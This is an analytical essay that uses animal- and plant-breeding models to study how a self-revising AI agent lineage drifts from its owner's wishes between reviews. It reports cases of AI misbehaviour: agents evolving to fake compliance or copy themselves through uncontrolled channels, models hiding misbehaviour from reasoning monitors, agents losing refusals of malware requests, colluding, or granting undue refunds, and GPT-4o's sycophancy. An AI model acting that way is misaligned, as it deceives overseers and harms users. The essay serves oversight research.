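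Selection depends much less on chance for traits that have a large effect on the test score, whether or not those traits help customers. Suppose the simulated customers accept almost any answer that comes with a voucher, so that offering one adds ten points to the score. A variant that offers vouchers then beats one that doesn't 92% of the time. If explaining the refund rules more clearly adds one point, a variant that does so wins only 55% of the time.

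The voucher habit could become common within a few generations of first appearing, while the clearer explanation might appear and disappear several times before Monday. Once the habit is common, the test also tends to keep it common, because a variant that stops offering vouchers loses ten points and will probably be retired before the manager sees it.

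## At what ratio does approval stop shaping which traits accumulate?

On Monday the manager may notice that some finalists push vouchers less than others and choose one of those, which moves the lineage back towards what she wants. Whether it moves far enough depends on how far the habit spread during the week and how much the finalists differ. Breeders make a similar calculation when they select for one trait but also care about others.

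### How breeders predict change

The *breeder's equation* predicts how far a trait moves in one generation of selection:

R = h² × S.

The selection differential, S, is how much the chosen parents exceed the average of their generation. The response, R, is how much their offspring exceed that same average. Walsh (2023), in *Short-Term Selection Response*, describes S as a change within a generation and R as a change between generations. Heritability, h², is the share of a trait's variation that comes from genetic differences parents pass on.

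Suppose a flock's sheep average 4 kg of wool a year, and the farmer breeds from animals that average 5 kg. The selection differential (S) is then 1 kg. If heritability (h²) is 0.25, the next generation will average 4.25 kg.

Breeders often use an equivalent form, which Firmat and Litrico (2022) give in *Linking quantitative genetics with community-level performance*:

R = intensity × accuracy × genetic standard deviation.

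Intensity is how many standard deviations the chosen parents lie above the average. Accuracy is how well the breeder knows each animal's genetic merit, from 0 (a blind guess) to 1 (perfect knowledge). The genetic standard deviation measures how much the animals differ in what they can pass on. If fleece weights in the flock have a standard deviation of 1 kg, the intensity is 1, the accuracy is 0.5 (the square root of h²) and the genetic standard deviation is 0.5 kg. Their product is again 0.25 kg.

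Selection on one trait also moves other traits that share its genetic causes. Breeders call this the *correlated response*. In units of genetic standard deviations, *Genetic parameters and potential of reducing tail and ear damage in pigs* gives it as

correlated response = direct response × genetic correlation.

The genetic correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the heritable parts of two traits go together. *Selection on Multiple Traits* (Walsh, 2023) explains that an ordinary correlation between the traits isn't enough, because it can also come from a shared environment. Sheep on good pasture may have both heavy fleeces and strong legs, but their lambs don't inherit the effects of the pasture.

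*Genetic Parameters of Methane Emission, Feed Efficiency, Feeding Behaviour, and Growth Traits* (Silva, Valente and colleagues, 2025) estimates what would happen if Brazilian breeders selected Nellore cattle for low methane emissions. The genetic correlation between methane and body weight was 0.91, so animals with genes for low emissions also tended to have genes for low weight. With the paper's selection intensity of 1.92 and accuracy of 0.5, one generation of selection for low methane alone would lower methane by 0.96 genetic standard deviations and body weight by 0.87 (own calculation).

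An agent's traits can go together for similar reasons. An instruction to keep replies short may both raise the score and discourage follow-up questions, and every descendant inherits both effects. Silva and colleagues assume about ten years between cattle generations, which gives the breeder time to weigh the animals, but the shop's lineage produces its next generation after an hour.

Firmat and Litrico treat accidental selection on unmeasured traits as negligible because they assume a breeder who selects strongly and knows what the selection favours. An owner who is away for 168 generations can't assume that, so a model of her choice has to include accidental selection.

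### The owner's choice as one more round of breeding

Take an unscored trait, such as how readily the agent welcomes follow-up questions, measured so that higher values are better for the owner. The automated test happens to favour lower values. Let the trait fall by an average of d per generation, with random variation around that average of standard deviation s.

After G generations, the average fall is d × G. The random changes partly cancel out, so the standard deviation of their sum is only s × √G.

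Now suppose the shop runs n separate lineages from the last approved version and shows the owner one finalist from each. All have fallen by dG on average, but they differ from one another with a standard deviation of s√G. She chooses the one that looks best. Her accuracy, a, is the correlation between how good a finalist looks to her and how good it is. By the breeder's equation, the chosen finalist is on average better than the rest by intensity × accuracy × standard deviation. This gives (own derivation)

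net change per review = −dG + i(n) × a × s × √G.

The intensity, i(n), is the expected value of the highest of n draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.56 for two finalists, 1.03 for four, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. Breeders' tables give somewhat higher figures because they describe large populations. *Cost and accuracy of advanced breeding trial designs in apple* gives 1.76 for the top tenth of candidates, which is higher than the 1.54 for ten finalists because the best of only ten may fall outside the top tenth of a large population.

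The fall and the owner's correction cancel out when

G* = (i(n) × a × s ÷ d)².

With ten finalists, an accuracy of 0.5 and s = 1, G* is about 59 if d is 0.1 and about 7 if d is 0.3. At one generation an hour, that is about two and a half days in the first case and under seven hours in the second. The table shows the average change for several review intervals (own calculation):

| Review every | G | Fall at d = 0.1 | Regained by choosing | Net change at d = 0.1 | Net change at d = 0.3 |
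|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 6 | −0.6 | +1.9 | +1.3 | +0.1 |
| Day | 24 | −2.4 | +3.8 | +1.4 | −3.4 |
| Week | 168 | −16.8 | +10.0 | −6.8 | −40.4 |
| Quarter | 2,184 | −218.4 | +36.0 | −182.4 | −619.2 |

Waiting longer between reviews gives the owner more variety to choose from, but the trait's fall grows faster than the variety. With four times as many generations between reviews, the trait falls four times as far, while the owner's selection can correct only twice as much. Over a week, seven daily reviews would raise the trait by about 9.6, while a single weekly review would let it drop by 6.8.

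At G*, the trait stops moving towards the owner's wishes on average and starts moving away from them. Approval weakens gradually beyond that point, with the owner's choice still offsetting a share √(G*/G) of the fall. With d = 0.1, that share is 59% for a weekly review and 16% for a quarterly one.

The owner could easily miss this change. With d = 0.1 and a review at G*, the average change is zero, but individual results have a standard deviation of about 7 (own calculation). She might see a clear improvement on Monday even though her reviews are now too far apart.

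### Where d comes from

Nobody seems to have measured d or s in a lineage of agents, so the values above are assumptions. The closest biological comparison is in *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits* (Kopp and Matuszewski, 2013), which concludes that populations usually cannot sustain genetic change faster than 0.1 standard deviations per generation. Faster change occurs, especially over a few generations and near human activity.

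This makes d = 0.1 fast by biological standards, although the comparison is loose. Biologists measure change against the differences among living individuals, whereas s is the random change in one lineage during one generation. The limit also comes partly from extinction, since a population that has to adapt faster may die out first. A shop, though, can keep its lineage running no matter how fast the agent changes.

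We can also estimate d from the correlated response. If each generation comes from the best-scoring of ten variants, selected with an accuracy of 0.5, and the heritable part of the score has a correlation of −r with the unscored trait, then the trait falls by 1.54 × 0.5 × r standard deviations per generation. The random change s is roughly one standard deviation, so d = 0.1 corresponds to r = 0.13, and d = 0.3 to r = 0.39 (own calculation).

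If the owner also chooses among ten with an accuracy of 0.5, her intensity and accuracy cancel those of the test, leaving

G* = 1 ÷ r².

G* is then 400 for a correlation of 0.05, 100 for 0.1 and 4 for 0.5. Even a correlation as weak as 0.1 between the score and an unwanted trait can outweigh the owner's choice within a week of hourly generations. A more accurate test makes this worse, because the trait falls faster for the same correlation.

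For the same reason, the owner can control some traits but not others. If the score is unrelated to whether the agent uses exclamation marks, d is zero for that trait and she can steer it however rarely she reviews. If the test rewards what she wants, d is negative and the trait improves even between reviews.

### What the model takes for granted

The expression for G* rests on these assumptions:

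- The trait falls by the same average amount in every generation. In reality breeders often find that a trait stops responding once the useful variation runs out, and an agent that already discourages every question can't get worse.
- Random changes are normally distributed and independent from one generation to the next.
- The finalists come from lineages that separated at the last review and have exchanged nothing since.
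- The owner judges only this trait, and her accuracy stays the same.
- She has to choose one of the finalists, and only the chosen one has descendants after the review.
- The automated test doesn't change between reviews.

The assumption about separate lineages matters most for the shop, because its simple loop keeps only one parent per generation. The ten finalists on Monday might all be variants of Sunday night's winner. If so, they inherited the same 167 generations of changes and differ only in the last edit.

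If the finalists' lines separated k generations ago, the owner's choice works only on those k generations:

net change = −dG + i(n) × a × s × √k.

Ten finalists can give the owner very little choice if they are all siblings. In that case k is 1, and the owner regains 0.8 instead of 10.0. The trait still falls by 16.8 over the week, so the net drop is 16.0. The break-even point is then about 8 generations for d = 0.1 and fewer than 3 for d = 0.3 (own calculation).

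Separate lineages avoid this but need more computing power, since each has to test its own variants. Recombination also makes finalists more alike, because a refund procedure that discourages questions can spread from one lineage to the other nine.

An owner also rarely cares about just one trait. Suppose she gives equal weight to four unrelated traits that vary equally. If she sees each one perfectly, her overall ranking has a correlation of 0.5 with any one of them. If her accuracy for each trait is 0.5, the accuracy used in the model drops to 0.25, and G* falls from 59 to about 15 (own calculation). Breeders have the same difficulty when they combine many traits in one selection index.

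Her accuracy may improve as reviews become less frequent, because finalists that have drifted further apart are easier to distinguish. But perfect accuracy would only raise G* from 59 to 237 generations, less than ten days at one generation an hour. For rare behaviour, accuracy is much lower than 0.5, since fifty transcripts per finalist will seldom show any difference.

### When the owner can only say yes or no

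Many owners see just one finalist, so n is 1, and i(1) is zero because they have nothing to choose between. If they approve every time, the trait falls by the full dG.

She can still protect the trait by refusing. Suppose that after a refusal the current version stays in service and the optimiser starts again from it, so the whole week's fall disappears. With weekly reviews, d = 0.1 and an accuracy of 0.5, different habits of approval have these average effects (own calculation):

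| What the manager does | Weeks with a new version | Average change per week |
|---|---|---|
| Approves every finalist | 100% | −16.8 |
| Refuses the worst-looking 5% | 95% | −15.3 |
| Refuses any finalist that looks worse than the current version | 26% | −2.2 |
| Chooses the best-looking of ten separate finalists | 100% | −6.8 |

An owner who approves 95% of the time has almost no effect on this trait. Even if she reviewed every generation, the trait would still accumulate.

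The strict veto protects the trait better than a choice among ten, but the shop discards the work from about three weeks in every four, including improvements that customers would have liked. The trait still falls slightly because the manager sometimes mistakes a worse agent for a better one. With this rule, she breaks even at about 23 generations if d is 0.1 and between two and three if d is 0.3.

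Whether the manager vetoes a finalist also depends on what she compares it with. Suppose the agent in use in January steers 2% of customers towards a voucher when they are entitled to a refund. That share rises by one percentage point a week, and she overlooks any difference smaller than five points.

If she compares each finalist with the last version she approved, she sees a difference of one percentage point every Monday and approves the finalist. After 20 weeks, the agent steers 22% of customers towards a voucher. Each approval was reasonable given that comparison, but nothing stops the total from growing.

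If she compares each finalist with the January version instead, she approves the ones at 3%, 4%, 5% and 6%. In the fifth week she refuses the one at 7% because it is five points above the January version, so the agent in service stays at 6%.

If an owner misses changes smaller than t, comparing each finalist with the last approved version can let through a change of almost t at every review, or nearly 52t over a year of weekly reviews. Comparing with a fixed reference limits the total change to about t, however many reviews take place. The owner will sometimes misjudge a finalist and let the total go a little higher, but the change becomes harder to miss as the agent moves further from the reference.

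The fixed reference limits the habit but doesn't reverse it. As long as the test rewards vouchers, the optimiser will keep proposing agents above the limit, and the manager will have to refuse them every week. The old version can also become a poor standard for other traits. If the shop changes its refund policy in March, for example, a finalist should handle refunds differently from January's agent.

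### How much information does an approval carry?

Information theory offers a second way to compare the owner with the test. One *bit* is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. An answer that is easy to predict carries less. If the owner says yes with probability p, her decision carries at most

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

bits. For p = 0.95 this is 0.29 bits. A choice between eight equally likely finalists carries up to 3 bits, because three yes-or-no answers are enough to identify one of eight.

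The test makes many more decisions than the owner. If it keeps one variant in four, its choices provide up to 2 bits of information per generation, or up to 200 bits over 100 generations. A single approval that the owner gives 95% of the time provides about 0.29 bits on average, so the test's decisions contain up to about 700 times as much information (own calculation).

These are upper limits. If a manager decides by flipping a coin, the decision carries a full bit because it is unpredictable, but it contains no information about the agent. The relevant measure is the *mutual information* between the decision and the agent, which is how much can be learned about one from the other.

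Noise reduces the test's figure in the same way. If the test chooses between two variants in each generation and picks the better one 60% of the time, each choice provides only 0.03 bits of information about which variant is better. A week of 168 generations then provides about 5 bits (own calculation, assuming either variant is equally likely to be better).

Control theory links information to control more directly. *Open-loop* control acts without checking the state of the system, like a heater on a timer. *Closed-loop* control responds to what it measures, like a thermostat. A theorem in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* compares how much each can reduce a system's entropy, which measures the uncertainty about its state:

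closed-loop reduction ≤ best open-loop reduction + information gathered.

According to *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, each bit of measurement can reduce entropy by at most one extra bit. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) mentions a similar limit inside living cells, where how well fluctuations in the number of molecules can be controlled depends on the number of signalling events.

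For the owner, a test written in advance is a little like the timer, since it runs without her looking at the lineage again. Her review is more like the thermostat, and can improve on the test by no more than what she learns from reviewing. The analogy is loose because the test measures every variant, and the theorem covers one action on a system rather than a week of selection. But it does show that an approval can't correct much if the owner learns almost nothing from the review.

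Neither count shows whose preferences shape the lineage. Suppose the manager writes a test that fails any agent that promises a refund the shop doesn't owe, and the test detects every such promise. The 200 bits of selection then favor agents that handle refunds the way she wants. She contributes less than a third of a bit on Monday, but she already decided how the agent handles refunds when she wrote the test.

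If the test rewards customers' ratings and the agent learns to hand out vouchers, the same 200 bits work against her, and d has the opposite sign. A single bit can also matter a great deal if it decides something important, such as whether to let the optimiser release its own winners. So the owner has not necessarily lost control just because the test makes hundreds of times as many decisions as she does, since what the test rewards matters most.

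### Can strict approval select for looking good?

The expression for G* treats the owner's accuracy as fixed, but selection may reduce it. If agents that look good to inspectors leave more copies, a lineage can come to look better without improving. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models when this would happen.

The population contains four heritable types of AI. A self-directed agent uses all its resources to make copies of itself. A compliant agent spends some of its resources on a service to people. A "display" agent stays self-directed but spends resources to pass as compliant, and an "escape" agent spends resources to copy itself through channels that people don't control.

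Inspectors apply a penalty, π, to any agent that appears self-directed, which reduces the number of copies it can make. A penalty of 0.3 removes 30% of its copies. Inspectors misjudge a share ε of self-directed and compliant agents, while the display and escape types always avoid the penalty.

In Lo and Zhao's example, compliance costs 10% of an agent's resources, display 15% and escape 20%, and inspectors are wrong 10% of the time. Relative to an unpunished self-directed agent, the types multiply as follows:

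| Type of agent | Penalty of 0.1 | Penalty of 0.3 | Penalty of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-directed | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.19 |
| Compliant | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Display | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Escape | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Type that selection favours | Self-directed | Compliant | Display |

Real compliance wins only when the penalty is between about 0.123 and 0.556. If the penalty is weaker, self-directed agents lose less from it than they would from providing the service. A stronger penalty also hurts compliant agents, because inspectors wrongly punish one in ten of them, and agents eventually do better by faking compliance than by complying and risking punishment.

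The range of penalties that favour compliance depends heavily on how often inspectors are wrong. If they are wrong 5% of the time instead of 10%, the upper limit disappears, and any penalty above about 0.11 favours compliance. At a 20% error rate, the range shrinks to between 0.16 and 0.28, and at 30%, no penalty favours compliance (own calculation from Lo and Zhao's formulas).

In the shop, a display agent would be one that pressures customers to accept a voucher in words that read like friendly advice. Refusal is the maximum penalty, since a refused finalist leaves no copies. In Lo and Zhao's example, a penalty of 1 favours display over compliance, 0.85 to 0.81 (own calculation). These numbers don't transfer directly, because their inspectors act in every generation and the manager acts only once a week. But selection could still favour display, and so weaken her later reviews, if her refusals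 guide the optimiser's next edits or if the automated test uses a language model that misses the same things she does.

Lo and Zhao cite experiments in which developers penalised AI models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models learned to hide the misbehaviour instead of giving it up. This result supports the general point, although those models changed through training rather than competition among copies.

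#### After control ends

Lo and Zhao also ask how long good behaviour lasts once people stop restricting which agents can multiply. In one case, people no longer give compliant agents any advantage, and the service costs 5% of an agent's resources. A fully compliant lineage then shrinks to 95% of its previous size relative to a self-directed one in each generation. After 50 generations, the ratio is

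0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.077,

or less than a twelfth of what it was. (This assumes that shared failures, such as a power cut that stops every copy at once, are rare.)

In three other simulations, people continue to help agents that have served them recover from shared failures. Compliance then keeps part of its value, and selection favours a mixture of compliant and self-directed behaviour. The population takes a median of 600 to 2,200 AI generations to come close to that mixture, depending on the simulation. The average share of compliant behaviour stays at 87% or more for the first 50 generations, but eventually falls to 48%, 38% and 20% in the three simulations. An inspection soon after control ended would therefore have overestimated how compliant the agents would remain.

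These changes are slow because the competing types grow at nearly the same rate. Lo and Zhao show that the time a rare type needs to overtake a common one is on average at least

log(1/z) ÷ growth advantage,

where z is the initial size of the rare type relative to the common one and the logarithm is natural. With z = 0.01 and a growth advantage of 1% per generation, this is about 460 generations (own example). With an advantage of 10%, it is 46.

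Lo and Zhao count AI generations per "human generation", the 25 to 30 years between human parents and their children, so these results are not forecasts for the time between two reviews. An AI generation in the paper is a cycle of training and deployment lasting between about three months and a year, so a human generation contains 25 to 120 of them. At the 50 per human generation used in these examples, 600 to 2,200 AI generations would take roughly 300 to 1,300 years (own calculation).

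The shop's loop could run 600 generations in 25 days, but it wouldn't necessarily reach the same point by then. The assumed 5% penalty for compliance applies to one long cycle, not to an hour of testing refund procedures. Lo and Zhao also warn that their thresholds are theoretical conditions rather than quantitative forecasts, because the most important parameters are hard to estimate. In their simulations of what happens after control ends, existing types compete without an optimiser editing them. A lineage could change much faster if its optimiser edited it to raise its score.

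## What happened when selection ran for many generations between checks?

Dairy breeders faced the problem of unscored traits decades before AI agents existed. Between 1964 and 2004, they selected US Holstein cows mainly for milk, and average yield rose 79%, from 6,309 kg to 11,324 kg a year. Fertility fell almost in a straight line over the same period. According to *Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle*, cows took about 30 days longer to conceive in 2004 than in 1964.

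The decline in fertility came from breeding rather than from changes in feed, housing or herd size over those 40 years. The University of Minnesota had kept two groups of Holsteins under the same conditions since 1964, selecting one for milk and leaving the other unselected. The selected cows followed the national trend in milk yield and fertility, while both stayed the same in the unselected cows.

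The breeder's equation predicts this kind of correlated response. *Genomic selection and reproductive efficiency in dairy cattle* gives a genetic correlation of about 0.35 between milk yield and "days open", the time from calving to the next pregnancy. For comparison, the shop's unscored trait had to have a correlation of 0.39 with the score to fall by 0.3 standard deviations per generation.

All this took very few generations. Van Tassell and Van Vleck calculated how old Holstein parents were when their offspring were born. In the last five years of their data, which end with animals born in 1981, the fathers of bulls averaged 11.0 years, the mothers of bulls 6.4, the fathers of cows 8.9 and the mothers of cows 4.9. These average 7.8 years, so there were about five generations in 40 years (own calculation).

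Breeders therefore had years to examine each generation before they bred the next, and G was one or less. They also had two of an owner's three powers, deciding what to score and choosing among the bulls. Fertility declined anyway because they chose bulls for the milk that the bulls' daughters produced.

The decline was also hard to see from a single farm. Only 1–10% of the variation in fertility traits is heritable, so a farmer whose cows were slow to conceive had little reason to suspect the bull. The unselected cows in Minnesota made the change visible by providing a fixed reference, just as January's agent did for the shop's manager with the voucher habit.

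### Shorter generations and a better index

Fertility entered net merit, the main US selection index for dairy cattle, in 2003. A few years later breeders also got a much faster way to judge a bull than by his daughters' milk, which took years. In *genomic selection*, a laboratory reads tens of thousands of DNA markers from a calf, and a statistical model trained on animals with known records predicts how good the calf's offspring will be. The first official US genomic evaluations came out in January 2009. *Genomic selection in United States dairy cattle* reports that within a few years, most breedings used bulls with only genomic evaluations.

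García-Ruiz, Cole and colleagues (2016), in *Changes in genetic selection differentials and generation intervals*, measured the effect on Holsteins after seven years. The average age of a bull's father at the bull's birth fell from about 7 years to less than 2.5, and his mother's fell from about 4 years to nearly 2.5. Cole and Null, in *Limits to selection in U.S. dairy cattle*, now put the generation interval at 2.2 years and count about seven generations since 2009.

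A bull is between four and five years old when his first daughters complete a milking season, and by then he may already have grandsons (own calculation from typical ages). For a single bull's family, G has therefore risen from one or less to about two.

Even so, García-Ruiz and colleagues found that the genetic trends for fertility, lifespan and health went from close to zero to "large and favorable". Annual progress in these traits became three to four times as fast, while progress in milk traits rose by 50–100%. Traits with low heritability gained most because a few daughters' records provide little information about them, whereas the model can combine records from many animals.

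The index and the faster test both contributed, and the figures in the abstract don't show how much each did. But the trend in fertility was already close to zero when genomic selection arrived, which suggests that the long decline had stopped before generations got shorter. The faster test then sped up the recovery, much as a lineage in Lo and Zhao's model moves quickly towards a corrected target.

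When generations became shorter, each one brought less genetic progress. *The impact of genomic selection on genetic diversity and genetic gain* (Doublet, Croiseau and colleagues, 2019) reports that generation intervals in French Holsteins halved and annual progress rose by 33%. Annual progress would have doubled if each generation had brought as much as before, so each brought about a third less. In the Montbéliarde and Normande breeds, each generation brought about a tenth less (own calculation).

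Holsteins have also become more closely related. *Inbreeding and runs of homozygosity before and after genomic selection* estimates that the average inbreeding coefficient of North American Holsteins rose from 0.12 in 2011 to 0.15 in 2016. The coefficient is roughly the share of an animal's DNA where both parents passed on the same ancestral copy. Breeders still have a lot of variation to select from. Cole and Null estimate that an animal with the best available version of every chromosome would generally score two to four times as high as the best living one.

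### When a prediction goes stale

Plant breeders can let G rise further, because they can use a model to choose the next generation's parents from their DNA before growing them in a field. The model relies on genetic markers that lie close to the useful genes and that plants usually inherit with them. Each round of crossing can separate a marker from its gene, and plants that carry the marker without the gene still score well.

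In *Dynamics of long-term genomic selection*, Jannink (2010) simulated long-term selection in barley. He started with marker data from 192 real breeding lines and treated 100 randomly chosen markers as the genes for an imaginary trait. In every cycle, the best 20 of 200 plants became parents. Over 20 seasons, breeders who waited for field measurements completed ten cycles, at two seasons each, while those who relied on the model completed 19, at one season each.

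The model-based method improved the barley faster at first. It plateaued after about 12 cycles, and by the end of the simulation the slower method was making more progress per season. The model-based method had lost many useful gene variants, and further selection could not bring them back.

New field data kept the model useful for longer. Its accuracy rose in seasons with fresh measurements, fell in the seasons between, and declined over the whole run. Jannink also cites an earlier simulation by Muir in which accuracy fell much faster when breeders selected on the predictions than when the population mated at random. Using the predictions therefore helps make them less accurate, because selection quickly spreads the markers that the model rates highly to every plant, and those markers then can't distinguish good plants from bad ones.

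To find out how often breeders need to measure, Jannink compared two schedules with the same total fieldwork. Breeders measured either half of the plants every season or all of them every other season. The difference in progress was minimal. How the shop's manager spread out her reading of transcripts also made little difference when she was looking for rare behaviour.

Changing the score helped more than changing the schedule. Useful variants that few plants carry are the easiest to lose, so Jannink gave extra weight to rare markers that the model estimated to be favourable. This raised total progress over 20 seasons by 14–28%, depending on the set-up, and reduced progress in the early cycles very little. When he assigned the genes' effect sizes at random, the benefit fell to 10–15%. An optimiser that favours unusual agents when selecting parents protects variety in much the same way.

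Later simulations also found that genetic variation declines. *The long-term effects of genomic selection* found that accuracy, progress and genetic variation all fell over 50 generations, but considerably less when breeders selected on measured performance. *Stochastic simulation to optimize rice breeding at IRRI* modelled the International Rice Research Institute's breeding programme. Selection on field performance used up 16–35% of the genetic variation in 30 years, while one scheme with two-year genomic cycles used up 69–75% in the first 15 years.

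Jannink used a simulation because replicated field experiments of this length would be expensive. He lists several ways his simulated barley is unrealistic, such as the absence of new mutations, so the 12-cycle figure shouldn't be applied to other crops, let alone to agents. Some of the mechanism doesn't apply to agents, since a shop that keeps an archive can recover a lost improvement. But the shop's automated test can lose accuracy just as the barley model does. For example, if the test uses a polite closing question as a sign of good service, every variant will soon end with one.

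### Agents that revised themselves

Experiments on AI agents cover far less time than 40 years of dairy farming. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) measured how safely agents behaved before and after they revised themselves, and coined the word *misevolution* for revisions that cause unintended harm.

In the experiment most like the shop's loop, Shao and colleagues ran AFlow, an optimiser that rearranges the steps an agent follows, for 20 rounds on programming problems. They selected the workflow that solved the most problems, then asked the agent to write malicious software. In a second experiment, a coding agent called SE-Agent worked on software problems for three rounds and wrote down strategies from its attempts. It read these strategies before it received the malicious requests.

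| What changed | Measure | Before | After | After, with a safety instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workflow, 20 rounds | Requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow, 20 rounds | Successful attacks | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |
| Saved strategies, 3 rounds | Requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Saved strategies, 3 rounds | Successful attacks | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |

Neither experiment scored refusal, since refusing never helps to solve an ordinary programming problem. The winning workflow had the model write three solutions and then choose one. The model tended to choose the most detailed, which for a malicious request is often the most harmful.

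This is good evidence that selecting for one ability can damage an unrelated safeguard, but weaker evidence that the damage builds up over generations. A single edit, which raised the number of solutions from one to three, may account for most of the change. AFlow also searches a branching tree, so the winner may have had fewer than 20 ancestors.

Harm did build up gradually when the model's parameters changed. Shao and colleagues trained two small models for 200 steps on problems the models had generated themselves. They tested the models' safety every ten steps, and it declined in small amounts throughout. For one model trained this way, additional safety training raised the share of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before the self-training.

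In another run, a customer-service agent handled 100 simulated conversations and kept a record of its actions and the customers' ratings. Every ten rounds, Shao and colleagues tested it with ten queries. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, then suddenly got much worse. Between rounds 50 and 60 it had refunded a customer who made an unreasonable request and had received a high rating, and from then on it treated refunds as a way to earn good ratings. This was one run with ten queries per test, so the timing could easily differ in another.

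Shao and colleagues also wrote such records by hand for 40 cases in sales, service, medicine and finance. Given these records, leading models acted against the interests of the customer or the company in over 60% of cases, and they never did so without the records. The result measures how easily a misleading record can influence a model, but not how often an agent would end up with one.

The tests on tools that agents wrote themselves involved even less evolution, since they covered only one step in a lineage. An agent wrote a tool for one task and could reuse it in a second. Across eight models, agents carried out the second task unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average, for example because the tool would unpack a file without checking where its contents would end up.

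In all these experiments, the only owner's power people used was to set the score or let the agent set its own. Nobody reviewed the agents during the runs, so the interval between reviews was the whole run. People tried to correct the agents only afterwards, and the corrections were partial. The safety instructions in the table recovered only about a quarter of the lost refusals (own calculation). Going back to the old version would have recovered all of them but lost whatever the agent had learned.

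#### Replication and criticism

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, found a similar effect with different agents. Their agents learned only from harmless tasks on websites or in a simulated household, and then received harmful requests. All seven models carried out more of these requests on all three benchmarks. On one benchmark, GPT-4o's rate rose from 37% to 50% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet's from 17% to 23%.

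The longer prompt alone could have caused this, because models sometimes lose track of instructions in long texts. To test this, Zhao and colleagues replaced the saved experience with extra instructions of the same length. In a version of the experiment where the agent kept learning as it worked, GPT-4o carried out 51% of the harmful requests with the experience and 38% with the extra instructions. The difference came from the content of the experience, which consists of ways to get things done and includes hardly anything about when to stop.

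Zhao and colleagues also tried to correct the problem by including refusals of harmful tasks in the agents' experience. The agents then carried out fewer harmful requests, but they also began to refuse harmless ones. Similarly, if the shop corrected its agent's generous refunds, the agent could start turning down customers with valid claims.

Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026), in *SEABench*, argue that comparing before-and-after averages, as Shao and colleagues do, can't show that a particular revision caused a particular failure, because some failures might have happened anyway. SEABench therefore runs every self-revising agent alongside a copy that can't revise itself. Both do ordinary work for a fictional user with linked emails, calendars and bank records, and then undergo safety tests.

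In one example, feedback on an early task led an agent to adopt a useful rule. The rule later made it disclose access information that the recipient didn't need, while its unrevised copy withheld the information. Das and colleagues found failures of this kind with all three models they tested, but the revised agents completed more tasks in all but one comparison.

These numbers don't measure how common such failures are. The benchmark starts with safety tests that the unrevised copy passes, then rewrites each one up to five times to find a version that the revised agent fails. This is a sensible way to prove that a danger exists, but it makes the unrevised copy look safer, and the revised agent more dangerous, than they would be in ordinary use.

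### When the reward points the other way

Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Alignment Tipping Process* that an agent can stop behaving well once it learns from experience that breaking a rule is rewarded. In their first experiment, revised in February 2026, an agent could solve maths problems either by reasoning alone or by running code, which cost more but was more accurate. The agent worked through up to five rounds of easy problems, which seldom required code, and read its past results before each new decision. Han and colleagues then gave it hard problems.

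| Model | Used code, before | Used code, after five rounds | Correct, before | Correct, after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6% | 47.1% | 32.5% | 25.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2% | 24.8% | 54.8% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained to use code (DPO) | 59.2% | 28.7% | 62.4% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained to use code (GRPO) | 57.3% | 17.2% | 59.2% | 45.2% |

DPO trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, and GRPO trains it on scores for its own attempts. Both made the model use code more often at first, but the effect was gone after five rounds. The fall in code use is large and fairly steady. The fall in accuracy is less certain because the percentages are consistent with a set of only 157 problems, where chance alone can move a score by several points (own calculation).

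The second experiment had eight agents decide in each of three rounds whether to collude. Those who colluded gained if the number of colluders reached a threshold, and lost otherwise. With a threshold of four, training had reduced collusion from 76.8% to 57.1% (DPO) or 35.7% (GRPO), but collusion rose again as the agents saw it succeed. With a threshold of six or eight, early attempts failed and collusion often fell almost to zero.

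In the third experiment, agents bargained over a number for six rounds, with some assigned to push it up and others to push it down. Untrained agents increasingly broke with their roles, but agents trained with DPO rarely did in any round. So experience doesn't always undo training, but Han and colleagues tested too few settings to predict when it will.

Their agents also didn't evolve in the sense used here, because nobody copied them or used a test to decide which to keep and which to retire. Only the record in the prompt changed, and removing it restores the original agent. The same is true of Zhao and colleagues' agents and of the service agent that learned to hand out refunds. These studies are evidence of what an agent can pick up from its own experience, which an optimiser may then select for or against.

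### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a fuller account of the release.

OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial when tested alone. One change added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. Users sometimes prefer a reply that agrees with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

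Before the release, the automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of OpenAI's release tests measured flattery, so the testers had no figure to support their impression. OpenAI released the model because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call".

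The user trial was a poor check on this fault. Training had already rewarded replies that users liked, and the trial measured the same thing, so a model that flatters people will do well in both. Only the expert testers, who judged the model by a different standard, gave a warning.

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. By Sunday, early use and user feedback had made it clear that something was wrong. That night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI noticed the model's flattery within days because it affected so many conversations.

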